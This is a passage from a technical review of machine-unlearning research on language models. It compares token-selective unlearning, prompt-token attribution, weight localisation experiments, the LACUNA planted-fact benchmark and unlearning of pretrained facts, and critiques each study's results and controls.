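| Weighted gradient ascent | All | 0.642 | 0.126 | 0.644 |
| | Top 20% | 0.679 | 0.095 | 0.665 |
| Negative preference optimisation | All | 0.471 | 0.214 | 0.601 |
| | Top 20% | 0.658 | 0.082 | 0.609 |
| RMU | All | 0.297 | 0.172 | 0.517 |
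| | Top 20% | 0.434 | 0.071 | 0.586 |

Hard selection improved both forgetting and retention for all four methods, and did the same in Phi-1.5 and Qwen-3-8B. Soft weighting usually helped too, but in Llama-2-7B, for example, it reduced the utility of negative preference optimisation from 0.601 to 0.554.

Part of the better retention could come from training on fewer tokens. Under hard selection, each chosen token keeps its original weight and the others get none, so the total weight on forgetting is smaller. The training that protects retained answers keeps the same weight and therefore has relatively more influence. Training on fewer tokens wouldn't explain why forgetting also improved, so that improvement is better evidence that the choice of tokens matters. The main experiments don't include a random 20% of tokens as a control.

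Wu and Zhou also varied the share of answer tokens used in training. Selecting 20% gave the best results, while 10% left some of the target knowledge in place. Selecting 60% removed less of the knowledge than 20% did, and extraction strength on forgotten answers rose to about 0.13.

### Factual and grammatical tokens

Wu and Zhou explain their results by arguing that names, dates and other factual tokens in the answer help the model forget, while grammatical tokens mostly add noise to the training signal. They prove that hard selection improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor on the order of $T/K$, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $K$ is the number that matter. For a 50-token answer in which 10 tokens matter, this factor would be about 5.

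The proof assumes that, on average, the two groups of tokens push the model's weights in perpendicular directions, which is close to assuming the conclusion. But "Seattle" and "in" pass through many of the same weights, so their training signals probably overlap.

PERMU separates the two kinds of token without labelling them. At the start of training, the slope for each answer token is $p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x')$, the amount by which noise lowers its probability, provided that negative values stay in the target. If noise lowers "Seattle" from 0.90 to 0.05 and "is" from 0.95 to 0.90, the slopes are 0.85 and 0.05, so the slope for "Seattle" is 17 times as large. TokenUnlearn's masking score uses much the same comparison, with a logarithm instead of a simple difference.

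This could help explain why PERMU's answers tend to stay readable. Asked for the first book by the fictitious author Hina Ameen, a model trained with gradient ascent repeated the invented word "Ameermunger", while PERMU's model gave a false but grammatical answer, "A Touch of Innocence". Wang and colleagues also report a higher average fluency score for the fast variant on TOFU, at 4.65 compared with 4.37 for the best alternatives. However, their measure is the entropy of two- and three-word sequences, which rises with variety, so a random string of words would also score well.

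Factual tokens are harder to identify in ordinary prose than in short answers. For WMDP, Wu and Zhou masked noun phrases in long passages instead of nouns in questions, and the gains were smaller. In Llama-2-7B, hard selection with negative preference optimisation lowered accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 34.7% to 32.8% and raised accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 54.8% to 56.9%. With gradient ascent, biology accuracy fell only from 42.2% to 42.1%.

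## Checking whether a removal reached the weights that hold the fact

A model that outputs "Portland" instead of "Seattle" after unlearning may still store the right city. Suppose unlearning changed only how attention at "of" reads from "le". The MLPs at "le" would still retrieve "Seattle", but that information would no longer reach the end of the prompt. Another wording of the question might use a route that still works, and a little more training might repair the broken one. Wrong answers alone therefore can't establish erasure, which means that the weights no longer contain the association.

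The high scores on alias questions after PERMU suggest that forgetting can depend on the particular tokens in a name. More generally, Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) report in *The Tokens Remember* that localised changes often fail to hold when the same text is split into different tokens.

### What happens to the key words in a prompt

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, compared how much each prompt token influences a model's answer before and after unlearning. Their tool, UNPACT, deletes one token at a time and measures the change in the answer's probability. For prompt $x$, token $x_i$ and answer $y$, the token's contribution is

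$$C(x_i, y) = \mathrm{LP}(x, y) - \mathrm{LP}(x \setminus x_i,\, y)$$

where LP is the log probability of the answer, averaged over its tokens. If deleting "Need" lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.90 to 0.05, that token would score 2.89. If deleting "the" lowered it only to 0.88, "the" would score 0.02. A negative score means that the token makes the answer less likely. Unlike the Model Sensitivity Metric, this score comes from a real change to the prompt, and it needs no access to the model's weights.

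The key tokens are those with the largest positive scores. Zhang and colleagues compared the sets of key tokens before and after unlearning using cosine similarity, which is the number of shared tokens divided by the square root of the product of the two set sizes. For example, two sets of four tokens that share two have a similarity of 0.5. If the similarity exceeded a chosen threshold, they counted the model as having kept its focus.

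The study applied six unlearning methods to three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the average share of cases in which the model kept its focus, separately for questions the models still answered correctly after unlearning and questions they now got wrong.

| Material to forget | Answer still correct | Answer now wrong |
|---|---|---|
| BBC news | 69.6% | 35.4% |
| Harry Potter books | 49.6% | 28.2% |
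| WMDP (biology) | 24.3% | 18.0% |

(The six published news figures for correct answers actually average 69.2%, a small discrepancy that doesn't affect the comparison.)

One question was about the pay rise that nurses and other health workers in Scotland accepted from April 2023. Before unlearning, the model's answer was 6.5%, and the key tokens included "What", "rise", "Scotland" and the first piece of "nurses". After unlearning, its answer was 7%, and those tokens had much less influence. Zhang and colleagues conclude that unlearning works mainly by disrupting the link between key words and the correct answer.

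Part of the drop may occur simply because the model's answer changed. The key tokens are those that support whatever answer the model gives, so when the answer changes from 6.5% to 7%, the two sets of tokens support different answers. The sets could differ even if nobody had tried to make the model forget anything. Scoring the original, correct answer in both models would be more informative.

A loss of focus also wouldn't show whether a fact was blocked or erased. If the weights no longer contained the pay rise, "Scotland" would have nothing to retrieve, so its influence on the answer would fall too. The better evidence against erasure is that Zhang and colleagues recovered much of the supposedly forgotten knowledge by changing only the prompt. Some of the recovered multiple-choice answers could be lucky guesses, but this is less likely for the news and book questions.

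### Unlearning in the right region and the wrong one

If unlearning often leaves the fact in place, an obvious remedy is to update only the weights that store it. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on TOFU with LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B-Instruct.

They treated value vectors as the places where a model stores facts. In the key-value account of MLPs, each column of the second MLP matrix is a value vector.

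Lee and colleagues first tried three published methods for finding the relevant weights, adapting each one to rank value vectors. They ran negative preference optimisation on the top 10% of vectors and, for comparison, on a random 10%. The random vectors gave a better balance of forgetting and retention than all three methods in both models. However, the margins were sometimes tiny, and the adaptation may have weakened methods designed for other units, such as individual weights.

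Poor localisation could explain that result, so the next experiment used a region known to contain the target knowledge:

1. They fine-tuned each model on the retain set alone, which gave them a retain model.
2. They chose 10% of the value vectors at random as the target region and trained the retain model on the forget set, updating only those vectors.
3. They chose another random 10% from outside the target region. They then ran unlearning twice from the same starting point, once in the target region (the oracle condition) and once in the other region.

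Training on the forget set therefore changed only the target region. The researchers used four unlearning methods and averaged the results over five random seeds.

They measured the outcome in two ways. The first is the area under the curve of retention against forgetting during unlearning, both measured by extraction strength. The second is TOFU's forget quality, the log p-value from a comparison with the retain model, taken when the unlearned model has lost 5% of its utility. Higher is better for both. The results for LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct are below.

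| Method | Area, wrong region | Area, right region | Forget quality, wrong region | Forget quality, right region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.586 | 0.593 | −10.33 | −10.00 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.625 | 0.619 | −9.45 | −8.56 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.497 | 0.492 | −13.26 | −13.60 |
| RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | −13.75 | −13.64 |

Across both models, the right region did better in 9 of the 16 comparisons, about what we would expect by chance, and every p-value for the difference was above 0.3. With five seeds, the experiment can't rule out a small advantage. No method got close to the retain model in forget quality, so the experiment compares locations only for methods that mostly failed.

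To check whether the training objective was at fault, Lee and colleagues also trained the MLP outputs at every layer to match those of the retain model. Updating the wrong region reproduced those outputs about as well as updating the right one. They conclude that effective unlearning doesn't require a particular set of weights, because a model can reach much the same state by changing other weights.

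When the researchers tried to erase the forget set by updating the wrong region, none of the value vectors that had learned it changed. Yet the model scored as well as one whose target vectors had changed, so the new weights must have counteracted the old vectors' effects elsewhere in the model. These scores therefore can't show whether the original association is gone. Hase and colleagues similarly found that edits at many layers could change an answer, regardless of the trace results.

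### Planting facts in known weights

To test whether unlearning reaches the weights that hold a fact, researchers need to know which weights those are. If they identify them with causal tracing or another attribution method, a good score shows only that two methods agree. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by choosing the weights before the model learns the facts.

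They used 1,200 synthetic people from an existing dataset, with personal details such as email addresses and phone numbers. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group a mask, a random 5% of the eligible individual weights, with no overlap between masks. The eligible weights include attention and MLP weights but exclude the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two transformer layers.

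During training, the mask determines which weights a text can change. If $g_i$ is the gradient for weight $i$ and $m_i$ is 1 inside the group's mask and 0 outside it, a text about someone in that group contributes

$$\tilde g_i = m_i\, g_i$$

to the update. Ordinary text, mixed in to preserve the model's general abilities, can change any weight. Boglioni and colleagues trained a 1B model from the OLMo 2 family and a 7B model from OLMo 3 in this way. Masks covering 1% or 2% of the weights were too small for the models to memorise a usable number of details.

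Three groups contain the people to forget, and three contain the people to retain. The unlearning tests cover email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, and use only details that the models had demonstrably memorised. In each test, the forget and retain questions cover different kinds of detail.

### Measuring localisation precision

Localisation precision is how well the weights a method changed match the weights known to store the target information. Boglioni and colleagues score every weight, for example by how much it changed during unlearning, and calculate the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC AUC).

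This curve shows how well the scores separate masked from unmasked weights. For every possible cutoff, it plots the share of masked weights that score above the cutoff (the true positive rate) against the share of unmasked weights that do (the false positive rate). The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen masked weight has a higher score than a randomly chosen unmasked one, with ties counting as half.

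Suppose two masked weights changed by 0.5 and 0.2, and three unmasked weights changed by 0.4, 0.1 and 0. The masked weight changed more in five of the six possible pairs of one masked and one unmasked weight, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUC of 1 means every masked weight changed more than every unmasked one, and random changes would give 0.5. The measure doesn't depend on a threshold between large and small changes, or on how few weights the mask contains.

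Boglioni and colleagues tried several scores, including whether unlearning reversed the change made when the model learned the facts, and reported each method's highest AUC. They compared three existing methods with an oracle. SimNPO, a version of negative preference optimisation, can change any weight. MemFlex, which Lee and colleagues also adapted, uses gradients to choose which modules to update. AlphaEdit edits MLP output matrices. The oracle is given the true forget mask and can change only the weights inside it, using gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set.

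The table shows the results for email addresses in the 1B model. Exact memorisation is the percentage of answer tokens that match the model's top prediction, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

| Method | Exact memorisation, forget set | Exact memorisation, retain set | Change in MMLU | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 58.8 | +0.1 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8 | 98.0 | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7 | 100.0 | −1.8 | 0.515 |
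| Oracle | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.2 | 0.915 |

SimNPO removed most of the email addresses from the model's answers while changing masked and unmasked weights almost indiscriminately. The pattern was nearly the same for every kind of detail in both models, with SimNPO between 0.512 and 0.516 and the oracle between 0.910 and 0.915. SimNPO also did much more damage to the 7B model. In the email test, it lowered MMLU by 28.8 points, while the oracle lowered it by 1.5.

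The oracle never changes an unmasked weight, so it may seem odd that it doesn't score 1. If the score is the size of the change and a fraction $f$ of the masked weights changed, then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = f + \frac{1-f}{2} = \frac{1+f}{2}$$

because the unchanged masked weights tie with all the unmasked ones. On that score, an AUC of 0.915 would mean that about 83% of the masked weights had changed.

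Under the same formula, a method that changed just 1% of the masked weights and nothing else would score 0.505, although every change was in the right place. An AUC near 0.5 can therefore mean that a method changed weights everywhere or that it changed very few. Boglioni and colleagues rechecked AlphaEdit and MemFlex using only the components these methods can edit, and precision didn't improve.

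Even that check may be unfair to AlphaEdit. Like ROME, it builds its change to a matrix from products of whole row and column vectors, so it can't easily change only a random 5% of the entries. It would probably score close to 0.5 even if it disabled exactly the right association.

### Leakage after further tuning

The researchers next tested whether the forgotten details could come back. They tuned the unlearned models on other people's details, which were in neither the forget nor the retain set. They then questioned the models repeatedly and counted how many of the 100 people in the forget set had at least one detail revealed.

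For email addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex left a large share of the forget set recoverable. SimNPO leaked less, and the oracle leaked least. Boglioni and colleagues take this as evidence that precise unlearning erases knowledge instead of hiding it.

The results for numerical fields complicate that conclusion. SimNPO had near-random precision, but for phone numbers and driver's licence numbers it resisted the extra tuning as well as the oracle did. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the 7B model, with an AUC of 0.500. So high precision wasn't necessary to resist the extra tuning in this test. The test may also have been too weak to expose some differences, since the 7B model leaked much less than the 1B model overall.

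Email addresses may have behaved differently because they are easier to guess. A model that has lost someone's address might still produce it from the person's name and the usual pattern of addresses, but it could not infer a licence number this way. Some of the leaked email addresses could therefore be guesses rather than addresses still stored in the weights.

The comparison with the oracle also changes more than the location, because the oracle uses a different training objective from SimNPO and updates far fewer weights. Boglioni and colleagues don't describe a run that uses the oracle's objective with a mask of the same size in the wrong place. Lee and colleagues did use this control, and the right region had no clear advantage, but they didn't test whether the forgotten answers came back after further tuning. Combining the two designs would show whether location matters for lasting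 removal even when it makes no difference to the immediate scores.

### How far planted facts resemble natural ones

LACUNA confines a fact to a random 5% of the weights, which training on ordinary text doesn't do. Its masks are unrelated to layers, neurons or attention heads, whereas the lookup account describes MLPs in certain layers acting together at the last subject token. Boglioni and colleagues also tried masks made of complete neurons and attention heads. Models trained with those masks memorised about as much, but the released models use the scattered masks. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that memory storage in ordinary models may not be very localised.

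The separation between groups also makes removal easier for the oracle, because changing the weights that store one person's email address can't overwrite the weights assigned to the people it should retain. In a natural model, the facts about which cities the Space Needle and Pike Place Market are in may share many weights, so even knowing exactly where one fact is stored wouldn't guarantee a clean removal.

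The AlphaEdit results also don't test causal tracing, because Boglioni and colleagues didn't trace their models. They used layers 4 to 8 in both models, following earlier work on AlphaEdit that recommended early-to-middle layers. Those layers may not suit the planted weights, which are spread through almost every layer. Tracing the models could still be interesting, because 5% of each layer might be enough to form an ordinary lookup at the last subject token.

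### Targeting the lookup instead of the output

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, studied natural facts and reached a more favourable conclusion about localisation. They argue that how the weights are found matters. Causal tracing, which they class as output tracing, identifies components by their effect on the final answer. It may therefore favour components that extract an attribute and pass it to the end of the prompt, and miss those that look it up.

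The researchers worked with Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. One dataset contained athletes who play basketball, baseball or American football. To find the lookup layers, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict an athlete's sport from the hidden states after each layer. They selected the MLPs in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. Probing doesn't work for CounterFact because its answers are too varied, so for that dataset they looked for MLPs whose effect on the answer passes through the extraction components.

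The main experiments used fine-tuning to replace an athlete's correct sport with another one. The methods that selected part of the model could update the same number of weights, so differences between them weren't simply due to the size of the change. Most methods succeeded on the wording used in training, but their results differed widely on multiple-choice versions of the questions. For selected athletes, only the edits to the lookup MLPs worked well in the new format, with accuracy more than 40 points above the other main methods.

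Edits that targeted the lookup also held up better against relearning. Retraining the models on the true sports of half the edited athletes recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten information about the other half when causal tracing had chosen the weights to edit, but only about 20% when the edit had targeted the lookup.

The relearning result comes from one task with three possible sports. Changing every basketball player to a golfer made relearning too easy to be informative, because the model could generalise from half the players to the rest. On CounterFact, retraining recovered almost nothing, whichever components the researchers had edited. The advantage of lookup edits in relearning may therefore not extend to facts with more varied answers, although these edits also did best on multiple-choice versions of CounterFact.

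In a further check, probes could still read the original sport from early layers with almost perfect accuracy after edits guided by output tracing, but far less accurately after edits to the lookup MLPs. Some of this difference comes from where the edits were made, because changing only later layers leaves the earlier hidden states untouched. The result is still valid, since the old sport remained available in those early layers. But it isn't independent proof that the lookup MLPs store the fact, because probes were also used to choose which MLPs to edit.

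It's surprising that causal tracing identified components involved in extraction, because Meng and colleagues' traces pointed to early-to-middle MLPs at the last subject token, which they interpreted as the lookup. The two groups may have used tracing to select different components, so this comparison doesn't settle whether the original maps were right.

Guo and colleagues' findings can be compatible with Lee and colleagues'. Changing later components may be enough to alter the answers on a standard test, while changing the lookup may make the new answers last. The email results in LACUNA fit this explanation, but the results for numerical fields don't, at least under the tuning test that Boglioni and colleagues used.

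### Facts from pretraining

TOFU and LACUNA both add facts to a model that has already gone through pretraining, the initial training on a very large body of text. This makes the experiments easier to control, but unlearning may work differently on facts learned in pretraining. Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Anatomy of Unlearning* with a benchmark of 28,600 facts from Wikidata. The benchmark is called DUAL in the conference version and DUET in the earlier preprint.

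They kept only facts that LLaMA-3.1-8B could already answer and ranked them by the number of Wikipedia pages linked to the subject and object. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model on all the facts. Both versions went through the same unlearning methods on the most popular and the rarest 5% of facts about cities. A separate language model judged whether the answers were accurate. These are the results for gradient ascent at the same learning rate:

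| Facts | Model | ROUGE-L, before → after | Judged accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | Pretrained | 0.766 → 0.918 | 0.915 → 0.804 |
| Popular | Fine-tuned | 0.935 → 0.206 | 0.862 → 0.261 |
| Rare | Pretrained | 0.691 → 0.476 | 0.584 → 0.368 |
| Rare | Fine-tuned | 0.987 → 0.350 | 0.773 → 0.507 |

After unlearning, the pretrained model's ROUGE-L on popular facts rose, but its judged accuracy fell. Borisiuk and colleagues describe the rise as an improvement, but it probably reflects a change in how the model worded its answers. On either measure, unlearning barely worked on popular facts in the pretrained model, while it removed most of them from the fine-tuned one.

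The pretrained model already contained these facts, so the fine-tuned model didn't learn them through fine-tuning alone. If unlearning had only undone the fine-tuning, accuracy on popular facts should have fallen to roughly the pretrained model's 0.915, but it fell to 0.261. Fine-tuning may have created a shared route for answering these questions, and unlearning may have disrupted that route without removing the older associations. The experiment doesn't test this.

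The difference also varies by model. In the pretrained version of Gemma-7B, gradient difference (the LACUNA oracle's objective) lowered judged accuracy on popular facts from 0.561 to 0.208. In the fine-tuned version, it lowered accuracy only from 0.907 to 0.886. A fact added by fine-tuning is therefore not always easier to remove, and a good result on TOFU is weak evidence about how well the same method would remove a fact learned in pretraining.

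Borisiuk and colleagues didn't test any localised methods, so DUAL can't show whether an oracle's advantage would carry over to pretrained facts. A direct test would require knowing which weights store those facts. In LACUNA, the weights that store each fact are known only because the masks were fixed before training. No one has a comparable mask for a pretrained fact like the Space Needle's location.
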